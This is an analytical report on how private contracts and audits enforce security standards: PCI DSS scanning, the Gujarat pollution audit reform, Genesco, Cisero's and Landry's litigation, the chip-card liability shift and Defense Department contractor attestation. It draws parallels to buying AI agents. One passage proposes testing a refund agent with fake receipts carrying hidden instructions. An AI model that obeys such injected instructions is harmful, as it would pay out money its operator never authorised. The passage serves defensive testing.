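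False alarms are unlikely to explain the result, because the researchers checked 100 of the sites by hand and found one false alarm. A bigger uncertainty is that they did not know which sites had passed an official scan. They assumed that most had, because acquirers require it. Some sites may have skipped their scans without the acquirer noticing, and others may have developed flaws since their last scan.

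The survey also contains some evidence that scans help. In the experiment, no service certified the shop until the researchers had removed a default database password and closed file directories that anyone could browse. Neither problem appeared on any of the 1,203 live sites. By contrast, 63% of the live sites lacked script checks, which only Scanner 2 had required.

This pattern would be expected if merchants mostly fix what a scan forces them to fix. One exception is outdated remote-login software, which all four approved services objected to but the survey still found on 9% of sites. Merchants also have their own reasons to change default passwords.

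### Who chooses and pays the checker

A merchant chooses and pays its own scanning vendor, so a vendor that fails too many customers may lose them. Jeremiah Grossman, who founded the approved scanning vendor WhiteHat Security, complained about this twelve years before the experiment, in an interview with Vaas (2007) in *Security Experts*. He described customers who disputed the severity of flaws because they needed to pass. WhiteHat sent them to another vendor that it thought would pass them more easily. Grossman saw no penalty for vendors that found too few flaws.

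Rich Mogull, an independent security consultant, told Vaas that merchants openly threatened to leave vendors that were too tough. Mogull also objected that scanning vendors could sell merchants repairs for the flaws they found, which would give vendors the opposite incentive, to find more flaws than necessary.

Bob Russo of the PCI Security Standards Council replied that vendors had to pass an "arduous" test of their tools. The rules did not require merchants to buy repairs from their scanning vendor, and vendors had to suggest a class of products rather than only their own. Nobody had reported an incident to the Council that would justify changing the system. But Russo also said the Council did not plan to investigate assessors whose certified clients turned out to be insecure, which made such reports less likely.

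The Council had become more active by 2019. It told Rahaman and colleagues that it routinely warned scanning vendors or removed them from its list after feedback from their customers. It also kept changing its test websites so that vendors could not learn the answers.

Customer feedback is a weak defence against leniency, because a merchant that wanted an easy pass has no reason to complain about getting one. The approval test can also miss leniency, because vendors know when they are taking it and may be stricter then than with a paying customer.

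The card networks could avoid both problems by setting up insecure shops of their own and secretly buying scans for them, as Rahaman and colleagues did. The researchers spent $1,198 on scans, using free trials for the two most expensive services. Even at $2,995 each, one scan from every approved vendor would have cost about $290,000, plus staff time to run the tests.

Merchants also choose and pay the assessors who audit them on site. The FTC (2016) ordered nine assessors, including PricewaterhouseCoopers, Verizon and Mandiant, to describe how they worked with clients and what else they sold those clients. The orders also covered bidding and staffing, according to Data Protection Report's *FTC Orders PCI DSS Compliance Reports* (2016). Alston Privacy's *FTC Announces Study of PCI DSS Assessment Companies* adds that each assessor had to state its assessment revenue and the percentage of clients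 it found compliant, and to supply at least two reports from 2015.

The orders opened a study and did not accuse any of the nine assessors of wrongdoing. The Council listed 346 assessors at the time. In *FTC To Study Credit Card Industry Data Security Auditing*, Dissent (2016) asked the FTC how it had picked these nine.

Clients can fix missing controls before the final report, so a high pass rate alone would not prove that an assessor was lenient. A better test would compare the pass rates of clients that did and didn't buy other services from their assessor. Repeating some of the audits would be better still, because only that shows whether a pass was correct.

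The agency returned to assessors' incentives at a public hearing two years later. According to the transcript, the FTC's *Competition and Consumer Protection in the 21st Century* (2018), a moderator suggested that assessors might be more independent if they had no chance of being rehired the next year. Malcolm Harkins of the security company Cylance agreed that firms should change assessors from time to time, mainly because every assessor has biases and blind spots. Environmental regulation in India offers some evidence on whether rotation is enough.

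### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The state of Gujarat requires many heavily polluting factories to submit an environmental audit every year. The factory hires and pays the auditor, who visits three times, measures pollution and reports to the state regulator. The written safeguards look strict. An audit firm may not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, each of its teams may audit at most fifteen factories a year, and the regulator can strike off an auditor who files false reports.

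Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement in partnership with the regulator. They studied 473 factories and randomly assigned about half of them to a reformed system for 2009 and 2010. It changed the auditors' incentives in four ways:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
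- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees (about $900), which was enough to cover the average cost of a proper audit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the measurements.
- In the second year, the fee depended on how closely the auditor's figures matched the repeated ones. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

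The researchers also had measurements repeated at a sample of factories under the ordinary system, without warning the auditors. The auditors had reported that 93% of factories met the limit for particulates, a common air pollutant, but in the repeated measurements 59% exceeded it. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, at 75% to 100% of it, compared with 19% of the repeated readings.

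Many auditors probably did not take all the measurements. Factories under the ordinary system paid an average of 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the sample, cost around 40,000.

The reform removed most of the false reporting. The figures below combine all the air and water pollutants and are derived from the paper's regression estimates.

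| System | Readings within the limit, according to auditors | Readings within the limit, when repeated | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 85% | 56% | 29 points |
| Reformed | 67% | 62% | 5 points |

Auditors' incentives evidently mattered more than their honesty. Fifteen audit firms worked under both systems in 2010, and they reported higher pollution where the reform applied. More honest auditors may have volunteered for the reformed system, but this explains little of the change.

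About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at factories in the reformed system, and the dirtiest factories had cut their emissions most. These factories faced the greatest risk from accurate reports, because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for the worst offenders. About a tenth of the factories had lost their water or electricity supply as a penalty at least once in the year before the study.

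Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. They argue that the parts depend on one another. An auditor could accept a higher fee and change nothing if nobody repeated the measurements. And if factories still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would attract business.

The same reasoning suggests that rotating assessors would not be enough for PCI DSS. Gujarat's three-year limit did not stop the false reports, and an auditor who has to give up one factory still needs other factories to hire it.

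Repeating only a fifth of audits can strongly deter auditors from falsifying results. If an auditor falsifies the results for ten factories and each has an independent 20% chance of a repeat visit, the chance that at least one is revisited is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%.

A card network could write most of this system into its rules. It could assign scanning vendors at random, pay them from a fee that acquirers collect from merchants, and repeat some of the scans. It would also have to penalise merchants that failed if it wanted to improve their security as well as the reports. Gujarat's regulator could penalise a factory by closing it, but Mastercard's published schedule lists no fines for its smallest merchants.

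A retailer that buys an AI agent usually can't choose the vendor's auditor, but it could refuse to rely on an audit the vendor commissioned, or share the cost of an independent one with other buyers.

### What critics mean by theatre

Compliance theatre is activity that produces evidence of compliance without the protection that evidence is supposed to demonstrate. Critics of PCI DSS have made at least four such charges: lenient checkers win business, the checks cover too little, paperwork displaces security work, and certificates mislead people.

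The best support for the charge that lenient checkers win business comes from the Gujarat experiment, which studied another industry. The scanner tests show that lenient services exist and that some cost very little. But Rahaman and colleagues had no data on which vendors merchants choose, so for the card industry the charge still depends on the accounts of insiders such as Grossman and Mogull.

Their tests also support the complaint that the checks cover too little, at least for small merchants. A remote scan can't detect stored security codes, for example. Rahaman and colleagues found that a scanner could check the answers to only 31 of the 340 questions in the most comprehensive questionnaire for merchants. For the other 91%, the acquirer largely has to trust the merchant's honesty and competence.

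Retailers complained more broadly that the card networks' own rules created much of the danger. Retail IT Insights' *NRF Calls PCI Standards 'Elaborate Patch'* reports that David Hogan of the National Retail Federation called PCI DSS an "elaborate patch". He wanted the networks to stop requiring merchants to store card data.

Michael Jones of Michaels told the 2009 hearing of the House Committee on Homeland Security that the retailer had to keep card numbers. When a cardholder disputed a purchase, Michaels had to find the receipt by card number or lose the money. Jones proposed that the networks give every purchase its own approval code, which shops could store instead of the card number. According to CU Times' *Card Industry Security Standards Draw Heat From Congress* (2009), a similar proposal had never moved forward.

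Card industry executives replied that stricter rules and new technology could be costly for small merchants, and Russo made the same point about encryption. Bennie Thompson, the committee's chairman, suspected that the card companies cared less about improving security than about shifting the cost of fraud to others. Testing scanners cannot show what the companies' motives were, but under either explanation merchants would still be storing card numbers they did not want.

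Jones also gave the most detailed example of paperwork, a PCI DSS rule that employees must acknowledge the company's security policy every year. It was one of more than 220 detailed requirements. Michaels had about 40,000 employees and could have more than 1,000 staff changes in a week. Assessors disagreed about whether everyone had to sign or only those who handled cards. Yvette Clarke, who chaired the hearing, put the cost of compliance at up to $18 million a year for the largest merchants.

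Thompson argued that the standard let companies "check boxes" without necessarily being secure. Russo agreed that a checklist was not enough and described the standard as a baseline.

Neither experiment measured how merchants' staff spend their time, so the claim that paperwork displaces security work remains untested. The scanner tests offer a little evidence against it, because satisfying Scanner 2 required real security work. The researchers removed 21 flaws from the shop's software and settings, though they also had to rewrite a harmless currency menu that the scanner wrongly flagged. Despite the criticism, Mogull told Vaas that large retailers had begun to encrypt data from payment terminals that they had previously left unprotected.

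A better test would follow merchants whose growing sales move them into a level that requires an on-site audit. If paperwork displaces security work, these merchants would spend more on compliance after the move but take longer to install security updates.

Every service in the experiment certified a shop with at least seven flaws that should have failed it, which directly supports the charge that certificates mislead. Mogull's own example is weaker evidence. Thieves broke into the payment processor CardSystems and exposed data on 40 million cardholders. The company said Visa had approved it in June 2004, but that was six months before the networks issued PCI DSS, and Mastercard said CardSystems had never shown that it met Mastercard's standards.

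People can also keep exchanging certificates they know are worthless. In Gujarat, factories, auditors and the regulator all told the researchers that the ordinary audits were unreliable. The factories kept buying the audits because the law required a report, and the regulator barely read the reports. Acquirers that receive millions of scan reports may behave similarly. The Council told Rahaman and colleagues that banks and card networks needed a faster, automatic way to inspect scan reports.

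A retailer that receives a certificate for a refund agent can repeat part of the test itself. Each month, without warning the vendor, it could submit ten fake refund requests with hidden instructions in the receipts. If the agent followed the hidden instructions in three of them, the retailer would know not to rely on a certificate stating that the agent resists such attacks. The contract would have to permit these tests and let the retailer share the results with other buyers, which some scanning vendors' terms forbid.

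## What court cases show about fines and who bears them

Most merchants pay a card network's charges without publicly disputing them. According to American Banker's *Data-Breach Case Could Have 'Explosive Solution' for Card Issuers*, what usually happens is that a merchant suffers a breach, its acquirer passes on the fine, and "life goes on".

The networks' system discourages lawsuits because the acquirer can deduct a charge before the merchant objects, and the merchant usually has no contract with the network to sue under. Appeals go to the network itself. In a panel discussion published by LexisNexis, the lawyer Craig Hoffman described an appeal as a letter asking the network to change its mind, and said the network replies that it stands by its figure. Dave Navetta, another lawyer on the panel, warned that the reserves banks hold back can leave a merchant without cash to buy inventory.

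The few disputes that reach court are therefore unusual, but they reveal calculations, internal reviews and contract terms that normally stay private.

### Genesco against Visa

From December 2009 to December 2010, intruders had software on the network of Genesco, a large American shoe and hat retailer, that copied card numbers as Genesco sent them to its banks for approval. *Genesco, Inc. v. Visa U.S.A., Inc* (2014), from the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Tennessee, describes the events, though not as findings of fact. Issuers had traced fraud on many accounts to cards used at Genesco, and Visa alerted Wells Fargo, one of Genesco's acquirers, in June 2010. That November, Genesco hired the investigator Trustwave, which reported that Genesco had violated three of the twelve groups of PCI DSS requirements and that each violation had contributed to the breach.

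Visa charged Genesco's acquiring banks, Wells Fargo and Fifth Third, a total of $13,298,900.16. Only $10,000 of this was a penalty for non-compliance, which eWeek reported as $5,000 for each bank. The rest was meant to compensate issuers for counterfeit fraud and related costs. Wells Fargo took about $12 million from Genesco, and Fifth Third took about $1.3 million.

Genesco sued Visa in March 2013, using claims that the two banks had assigned to it. It argued that Visa had no factual basis for the charges and had broken its own rules. Visa's files partly supported this argument. In July 2011, a Visa employee had reviewed Trustwave's report and disagreed that Genesco had violated the firewall requirement, but agreed with the other two findings. Visa's formal decision still cited all three violations.

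Genesco also argued that its servers had overwritten the intruders' files at each restart. If so, the thieves may have obtained fewer card numbers than Visa assumed.

In July 2013, the judge let Genesco's claims proceed. According to Davis Wright Tremaine (2013), the judge accepted that the charges might be an unenforceable penalty because they might bear no relationship to actual losses. The ruling meant only that Genesco had an arguable case.

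Genesco and Visa settled in May 2016. Genesco (2016) told investors that it recorded a $9.0 million gain from the settlement, about 68% of the sum it had sued for, but did not disclose the terms. Visa may have doubted its case, or it may have paid to avoid a judgment that other merchants could use. Genesco spent more than three years in litigation, which few small merchants could afford.

### A restaurant against its bank

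Cisero's, a restaurant in Park City, Utah, faced much smaller charges. In March 2008, Visa told the restaurant's acquirer, U.S. Bank, that criminals had apparently made fraudulent purchases with cards used there. Two forensic firms found no concrete evidence that anyone had stolen card data from the restaurant, but they found that its payment system stored unencrypted card numbers, which violated PCI DSS.

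According to a Wired report reproduced on dotat.at, Visa put the restaurant's liability at $1.33 million but charged $55,000, and the owners said Visa never explained either figure. Mastercard could have fined the restaurant up to $100,000 for storing the card numbers but chose $15,000. It added $13,849 for losses that two card issuers had reported.

These charges add up to $83,849, but Wired put the total at about $90,000. U.S. Bank took about $10,000 from the restaurant's account, and its affiliate Elavon sued for another $82,600, which implies about $92,600. The report does not explain the difference.

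Elavon had to sue because the owners, Stephen and Theodora McComb, refused to pay and closed the account. The lawsuit gave them a chance to countersue. In NACS's *Eatery Fights Credit Card Fines in Court*, Scott DeFife of the National Restaurant Association said that banks rarely sue merchants over such charges, and that this suit let the restaurant answer, "Prove it and show us your math."

The McCombs argued that nobody had proved a breach. One of the forensic firms had found that most of the fraud reported by the two issuers involved card numbers that weren't on the restaurant's system. The McCombs also said they had signed their contract four years before PCI DSS took effect. The bank had mentioned the new rules only through a web address on six printed statements, and the McCombs banked online.

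In September 2012, the judge let Cisero's amend its counterclaim to specify duties the bank owed it outside the contract. According to The Green Sheet's *Cisero's amends counterclaim in Elavon case* (2012), the restaurant argued that the bank should have warned it about defects in its payment system and told it how to challenge fines. No published judgment appears to have settled whether the charges were lawful.

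### The rule against penalties

Genesco and Cisero's both invoked contract law's old rule against penalties. A contract may set in advance what a party will pay for breaking it, an arrangement called liquidated damages. But if the sum is out of proportion to the harm the parties could have expected, courts treat it as a penalty and will not enforce it.

Visa's contracts with acquirers follow California law, which presumes that clauses setting a charge for a breach are valid in commercial contracts. A challenger must show that the clause was unreasonable when the parties agreed to it, and the actual loss is irrelevant. One court refused to enforce a clause that set the same $2,500 charge for at least nine different breaches.

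Sally Beauty, a chain of beauty-supply stores, tested Visa's charges against this rule. Hackers broke into its payment system in 2015 for the second time in just over a year, and Visa charged its acquirer $14,294,740.36. Chief Justice Sudderth, in *Visa Inc. v. Sally Beauty Holdings, Inc*, explains the method, which amounts to

Charge = F + k × N

After a breach, Visa charges the acquirer for the additional counterfeit fraud on the exposed cards, plus a fixed sum of about $2.50 to $7 for each eligible account. If a breach led to $2 million in extra fraud and exposed 200,000 eligible accounts, and the fixed sum was $5, the charge would be $3 million. Visa leaves out fraud above $3,000 on any one account and limits an acquirer's total liability.

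Sally Beauty argued that Visa could not collect for losses that the issuers had suffered, not that the formula exaggerated those losses. The trial court agreed and ordered Visa to repay the money, but a Texas appeals court reversed that decision in 2021. Sudderth compared the card system to a building project, in which a contractor can recover money that it owes its subcontractors because of someone else's breach.

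The appeals court also revived Visa's fraud claim against Sally Beauty. Between the two attacks, the retailer had signed a statement that it complied with PCI DSS, and Visa alleged that the statement was false. If such a claim succeeded, a misleading statement of compliance could expose a merchant to a lawsuit from a network it had no contract with.

The rule against penalties makes it harder to deter violations by contract than by statute. When some violations go undetected, a charge may have to exceed the harm to be an effective deterrent. A legislature can set a fine that high to punish offenders, but a court might refuse to enforce a contract that did the same. A retailer that charged its AI vendor $50,000 for any missing safeguard, however minor, would run a similar risk of the charge being unenforceable. It would do better to base the charge for each failure on the harm that failure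 is likely to cause.

### Where the loss comes to rest

Landry's, which owns restaurants, hotels and casinos, lost card data to hackers between May 2014 and December 2015. An investigator counted about 180,000 exposed cards and found that employees had shared an administrator password. Visa charged Chase, the bank that processed Landry's card payments, about $12.5 million, and Mastercard charged it about $10.5 million. Chase appealed to both networks using arguments from Landry's. Mastercard reduced its charge by about $3 million, but Visa did not reduce its charge.

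Chase then sued Landry's for the remaining $20 million or so. Landry's replied that Chase first had to prove in court that Landry's had violated PCI DSS. A federal appeals court rejected this argument in *Paymentech, L.L.C. v. Landry's Incorporated* (Duncan, 2023). The contract left it to Visa and Mastercard to decide whether Landry's had violated the standard, so the judges did not have to consider whether the investigator's report was right.

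Landry's could not recover the money from the networks either. It claimed the right to take over Chase's position against them, as an insurer can after paying a customer's loss, but Duncan held that Landry's had paid its own debt. Genesco and Sally Beauty were better placed to sue because their acquirers had assigned their claims to them. A merchant may therefore need its bank's help to challenge a charge that the bank has already passed on to it. Law360's *Paymentech, LLC et al v. Landry's Inc* reports that Landry's and JPMorgan Chase ended their dispute in July 2023.

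A differently worded contract can leave the loss with the payment processor. The retailer Spec's had a contract that excluded liability for consequential damages, meaning indirect losses from a breach of contract. According to Manatt's *Retailer Wins Lawsuit Against Its Merchant Processor*, a federal court ruled that the card networks' charges were consequential damages. Spec's therefore owed nothing, and its processor, First Data, had broken the contract by taking the money from Spec's card sales. An appeals court upheld the decision. Limits on liability in an AI vendor's contract could similarly leave the buyer to pay for the vendor's failure.

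Merchants' insurance may not cover the networks' charges. The restaurant chain P.F. Chang's had to reimburse its acquirer for about $1.9 million in Mastercard charges after a 2014 breach. A federal court in Arizona ruled in 2016 that the chain's cyber insurance did not cover this sum, largely because the policy excluded liabilities taken on by contract. Almost all merchants accept the networks' charges by contract. Landry's insurer did have to defend it against Chase's suit, according to The Texas Lawbook, but a duty to defend covers legal costs and doesn't by itself oblige the insurer to pay the $20 million.

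### Banks outside the contract

Issuers that want to recover more than the networks collect for them have to sue the merchant, with which they have no contract. The economic loss rule, which restricts claims for purely financial losses, often blocks these suits. If a careless driver crashes into a shop, the owner can claim for the broken window, but if the crash only closes the road, the owner usually cannot claim for the day's lost sales. Courts fear that liability for such losses would have no clear limit, and they expect businesses to protect themselves by contract where they can.

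Sudderth cites a Texas case in which a builder could not sue a project's architect for negligence over faulty plans. The builder had to rely on its contract with the owner, much as an issuer has to rely on its contract with Visa.

Issuers obtained settlements despite the rule. TJX defeated some of the banks' claims, but according to PYMNTS, it paid more than $130 million in cash altogether to resolve litigation over its breach.

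The banks also overcame early challenges to their claims against Target and Home Depot. In 2014, a federal judge in Minnesota let them pursue Target for negligence. In 2016, a federal judge in Georgia ruled that the economic loss rule did not block their case against Home Depot, because the retailer had a duty, independent of any contract, to protect card data.

In 2015, Target agreed to pay up to $67 million to Visa issuers and $39.4 million to settle the banks' class action. About $19 million of the class settlement went through a Mastercard programme. Issuers had earlier rejected a Mastercard deal worth up to $19 million, so their lawsuit roughly doubled the amount offered outside Visa's programme. Home Depot settled with banks for $25 million in 2017, after paying at least $134.5 million through arrangements with the card networks.

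The networks' arrangements therefore accounted for roughly four-fifths of the money in each case. This supports the view that private rules can compensate banks on a large scale. But the lawsuits produced additional money, and the threat of a judgment may have led Target to offer more in its negotiations with Visa.

### When legislators and regulators stepped in

Three states wrote parts of the card industry's standard into law.

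| State | In force from | Main duty | Effect after a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minnesota | 2007 | Merchants may not keep security codes, PINs or full magnetic-stripe data after a payment is approved, with a short grace period for PIN debit cards | Banks can recover their costs from a merchant that broke the ban |
| Nevada | 2010 | Businesses that accept cards must follow PCI DSS | Compliant businesses owe no damages unless they were grossly negligent or acted deliberately |
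| Washington | 2010 | Large merchants and payment processors must take reasonable care of card data | Banks can recover the cost of replacing cards, unless the firm had encrypted the data or passed a PCI DSS audit in the past year |

Minnesota let banks sue without relying on a contract or negligence law, and banks used that claim against Target. Washington instead encouraged merchants to get certified. Its law prevents anyone from revoking the audit result after a breach, whereas Mastercard reduces its charges only if the merchant was compliant when the breach occurred. Washington's approach gives businesses more certainty, but it could protect a merchant whose assessor had overlooked serious flaws.

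The FTC made PCI DSS part of a settlement with the hotel company Wyndham. Hackers had broken into Wyndham's systems three times in 2008 and 2009. The FTC alleged that the breaches exposed more than 619,000 card accounts and caused over $10.6 million in fraud. In August 2015, a federal appeals court confirmed that the FTC could treat poor data security as an unfair business practice. Wyndham settled that December and agreed to annual PCI DSS audits under a 20-year order.

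Wyndham paid no fine, but the FTC's order required more than the industry's standard. Wyndham's auditor had to certify its own independence and check that the company treated its franchised hotels' networks as untrusted. The order used the industry's technical rules while addressing one of the weaknesses in how the industry checked compliance with them.

Acquirers also need the courts when a merchant's card sales stop. Once the McCombs had closed their account, Elavon had to sue like any other creditor. A retailer that buys an AI agent is usually in this weaker position from the start, because it can withhold only the fees it owes the vendor. It could make a lawsuit simpler with a contract that names an independent investigator whose findings bind both sides. The ruling against Landry's suggests that courts will uphold such an agreement between experienced businesses.

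### The merchants who never reach court

Court cases show how charges move between companies after something goes wrong, but they cannot show how often the threat of a charge prevents a breach. A merchant that improves its security because it fears a $13 million bill, and then avoids a breach, has nothing to sue over. Merchants that pay small fines without objecting don't appear in court records either.

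The cases include examples of deterrence failing. Sally Beauty suffered its second breach despite the prospect of a large charge. The McCombs said they learned of the security rules only when they were told they might have broken them. If so, the threat of a fine could not have deterred them. But lawsuits over breaches will always overrepresent such failures. Measuring deterrence would require the networks' records of all their charges, including undisputed ones, and data on whether similar merchants strengthened their controls when the charges rose.

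## Chip-card liability and defence contracts as comparison cases

PCI DSS combines a long list of controls with yearly validation and occasional large charges, so it is hard to tell from its record which part is weak. Two other contract regimes each change one part. In October 2015, the US card networks began changing who paid for fraud to push merchants and banks towards chip cards, without auditing anyone's controls. The US Defense Department, a buyer with far more power than any retailer, kept its security requirements but changed how it checks that contractors meet them.

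### Who pays for a counterfeit card

A magnetic stripe gives the same data at every purchase, so a thief who copies it can make a working duplicate. A chip generates a new code each time, which makes copied data almost useless at a chip terminal. The protection works only if the issuer sends out chip cards and the merchant installs terminals that read them.

Issuers used to bear most losses from fraud in shops. Hayashi (2025), in *Did Card-Present Fraud Rates Decline in the United States*, sets out the rule that replaced this arrangement on 1 October 2015:

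| | Merchant has a chip terminal | Merchant has no chip terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer has sent out a chip card | Issuer pays | Merchant pays |
| Issuer has not sent out a chip card | Issuer pays | Issuer pays |

An issuer could therefore pass its fraud losses to merchants that still read magnetic stripes, but only after it had paid for chip cards. A merchant could avoid those losses by buying a chip terminal.

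The issuer collects through a chargeback, which reverses the payment. The merchant's processor takes the money from the merchant's account, and the merchant can dispute the chargeback. Transaction data show whether the terminal read the card's chip or its magnetic stripe, so nobody has to visit the shop to check.

The rule was flawed at first because merchants couldn't use a new terminal until it was certified. *The Initial Effects of EMV Migration on Chargebacks in the United States* (Hayashi, Markiewicz and Minhas, 2018) reports that certification delays left some small and midsize merchants liable even though they had bought the equipment. Visa responded within a year by limiting chargebacks. From July 2016 it stopped issuers from charging back counterfeit purchases below $25, and from October it made issuers bear the loss after ten fraudulent purchases on one account.

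### How quickly merchants adopted chips

Chip payments rose from 3.2% of in-person card spending in 2015 to 26.4% in 2016, according to a Federal Reserve survey of card networks (Gerdes, Greene and Liu, 2018, *Changes in U.S. Payments Fraud from 2012 to 2016*). By 2022 the share was nearly 90% for credit cards and ordinary debit cards, according to Hayashi.

Merchants had a clear financial reason to switch to chip payments. Hayashi and colleagues compared data from payment processors for the year after the rule took effect with data from two years earlier, and found that merchants' losses from in-person fraud had risen from $1.02 to $6.88 per $10,000 of sales. In the later year, merchants lost $9.24 per $10,000 on magnetic-stripe payments and 2 cents per $10,000 on chip payments.

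The amount at stake varied by industry:

| Type of merchant | Fraud loss per $10,000 of stripe sales | Chip share of in-person sales |
|---|---|---|
| Department, big-box and clothing stores | $25.43 | 32% |
| Grocery, food and drug stores | $12.56 | 46% |
| Travel | $8.96 | 18% |
| Gas stations | $5.29 | 1% |
| Restaurants | $2.99 | 13% |

At these rates, a department store with $10 million of stripe sales would lose about $25,400 a year, while a restaurant with $1 million would lose about $300, which might not pay for a terminal. Merchants with the most to lose adopted chips faster, as the incentive model would predict. Some of this pattern may instead arise because thieves concentrate on the remaining stripe payments in industries where chips are common.

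A before-and-after comparison can't rule out that merchants would have bought the terminals anyway. The networks announced the change in 2011 and 2012, and large breaches such as Target's gave retailers other reasons to invest. But the timing, the differences between industries and the very low chip share at gas stations, whose pumps were exempt, suggest that the rule was an important cause. No US law required chip cards, so this is better evidence for enforcement by private contract than the PCI DSS compliance data.

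### What happened to counterfeit fraud

Visa (2019) reported that the value of counterfeit fraud fell by 62% across all US merchants between September 2015 and March 2019, and by 87% at merchants that had completed the upgrade to chip payments. Visa counted a merchant as fully upgraded only if at least 75% of its in-person sales used a chip card at a chip terminal. The 87% figure therefore excludes merchants that still took many magnetic-stripe payments, and those merchants probably had more fraud.

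Federal Reserve data show a smaller initial fall. Counterfeit fraud across all cards dropped by 14% in the first year, from $3.05 billion to $2.62 billion. Gerdes and colleagues caution that two years of data support only limited conclusions.

The longer record covers debit cards from large issuers, which account for more than two-thirds of ordinary debit spending. Hayashi separates payments over Visa, Mastercard and Discover from those over networks such as Star and Pulse, which traditionally require a PIN. The 2023 figures come from Hayashi's *New Data on Card-Present and Card-Not-Present Fraud Rates* (2026).

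| Year | Counterfeit fraud per $10,000 of in-person debit spending: Visa, Mastercard and Discover | Counterfeit fraud per $10,000 of in-person debit spending: PIN networks |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | $9.00 | $3.20 |
| 2017 | $6.60 | $4.40 |
| 2021 | $9.10 | $1.70 |
| 2023 | $8.00 | $2.20 |

Counterfeit fraud on the largest networks fell by about a quarter in two years but was back at its old level by 2021, even though most payments by then used chips. Visa's figures don't directly contradict this series, because they end in 2019, include credit cards and measure total dollars, but the difference shows why a network's own success figures need a second source.

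Hayashi suggests that card skimming may explain part of the rebound. Criminals hide a device in a card reader, copy the stripe and make a counterfeit card with a deliberately damaged chip. The terminal then falls back to reading the stripe. The liability rule rewarded merchants for installing chip terminals, but issuers generally bear the loss from fallback payments at those terminals, so the merchants have little financial reason to refuse such payments.

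The same data suggest a weakness in the American design. Australia and France had counterfeit fraud of only about 10 cents per $10,000 in 2021. Some countries adopted chips under government initiatives or mandates, and many combined them with PINs, whereas American credit cards required only a signature at first and neither a signature nor a PIN after 2018. The comparison can't separate the effect of public mandates from that of PINs or an earlier start. But fraud with lost or stolen cards, which a chip can't prevent without a PIN, nearly tripled on the largest US debit networks between 2015 and 2021.

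### Fraud online and losses for cardholders

In the first year's figures, fraud appears to have simply moved from shops to the internet. In-person fraud fell by $0.77 billion between 2015 and 2016, while remote fraud, most of it online, rose by $1.17 billion. Merchants are generally liable for remote fraud whether or not they have chip terminals, so the new rule gave them no new reason to prevent it.

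*Card-Not-Present Fraud Rates in the United States* (Hayashi, 2025) finds a more gradual change on debit cards. On the largest networks, remote fraud rose from $14.30 to $16.90 per $10,000 of remote spending between 2013 and 2015, before the rule took effect, and by less than $2 over the following two years. Remote debit spending on these networks grew from $360 billion in 2011 to $1.8 trillion in 2021. Much of the increase in online fraud would therefore have happened without chip cards, because people bought more online.

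Total fraud on large issuers' debit cards rose from $7.80 per $10,000 of spending in 2011 to $17.60 in 2023, according to the Federal Reserve's *Regulation II (Debit Card Interchange Fees and Routing)*. Remote purchases accounted for 54.3% of the 2023 losses and counterfeit cards for 17.5%.

Issuers had bargained for the change through the networks, and their share of these losses fell from 59.8% in 2011 to 28.3% in 2023. Merchants' share rose from 38.3% to 49.9%, and cardholders' share rose from less than 1.8% to 21.8%, even though federal law limits what cardholders can lose if they report fraud promptly. Prepaid cards explain part of the rise in cardholders' share, because their holders bear more than half of the fraud losses on them. Hayashi could not identify the full cause but suggests that issuers may have become stricter about refunds or customers slower to report fraud. A rule that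 divides losses between two businesses doesn't guarantee that those businesses will bear them.

### The delay at the fuel pump

The networks gave fuel pumps an extra two years, until October 2017, because pump equipment is complicated. In December 2016, Visa and Mastercard moved the date to October 2020, according to NAFCU's *Visa, MasterCard push EMV liability shift for gas pumps to 2020*. Visa (2020) cited the pandemic when it delayed its own deadline to 17 April 2021, five and a half years after the deadline for shops.

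American Banker's *EMV deadline nears for gas stations, but many won't make it* describes a survey of fuel retailers before that last deadline. The 55 responses covered 18,819 sites, and 31% of station operators had no chip readers at their pumps. All of these operators said the cost was too high, and about two-thirds said the risk did not justify it. Replacing a pump costs at least $10,000, far more than a terminal inside a shop. Many retailers were also waiting for software or certification, so greater liability could not have got chip readers working at their pumps immediately.

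The exemption was costly for card issuers, which were bearing most of the cost of skimming at pumps, according to Krebs on Security (2016). Gas stations' own losses also rose in the year after the rule took effect elsewhere, from $1.31 to $5.28 per $10,000 of in-person sales. Hayashi and colleagues think criminals may have attacked stripe readers more heavily while they still could. Another possible cause is that the exemption covered pumps but not the tills inside.

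During the delay, Visa used a milder rule. It tracked counterfeit fraud at individual stations and let issuers recover losses from the acquirer when a station's fraud was excessive. This spared stations with little fraud the cost of new pumps, but the exemption did not protect the worst ones.

### Why counterfeit fraud suits a liability rule

The networks recorded 23.8 million counterfeit card payments in 2016, averaging about $110 each. These payments are frequent enough that a merchant can estimate next year's losses from last year's. Cardholders check their statements and report purchases they didn't make, so each loss has a date and an amount. The transaction data then show who has to pay.

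A data breach has none of these advantages, so the card networks have to estimate the losses, and merchants such as Genesco have gone to court over the estimates. A chargeback for one counterfeit purchase equals the fraudulent payment, so it needs no formula and is much harder to challenge as a penalty. It is also small enough for most merchants to pay.

### Self-attestation by defence contractors

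The Defense Department shares sensitive but unclassified information with contractors that make its parts and software. Its contracts require them to protect this information with controls from a federal standard, NIST SP 800-171. For years the department mostly relied on contractors to report their own compliance. They could submit imperfect scores and still be eligible for work, according to Tevora's *CMMC Compliance Deadlines in 2026*.

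The department's inspector general audited this arrangement in 2019 and found that contractors were not consistently using required controls such as strong passwords and multifactor authentication (a second proof of identity). Contracting offices had no process for checking compliance before awarding a contract. The auditors visited too few companies to establish how common the lapses were, but they showed that a contractual duty and a contractor's promise were not enough to ensure compliance, even when the buyer was the US military.

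The False Claims Act gives contractors a reason to report honestly. It lets the government recover up to three times its losses from a company that obtains federal money by deception, and whistleblowers receive a share. In March 2025, the defence contractor MORSECORP agreed to pay $4.6 million to settle such a case. According to the Justice Department, the company had reported a score of 104 on a scale from −203 to 110, and a consultant later told it that the correct score was −142. The company then took almost a year to correct its report.

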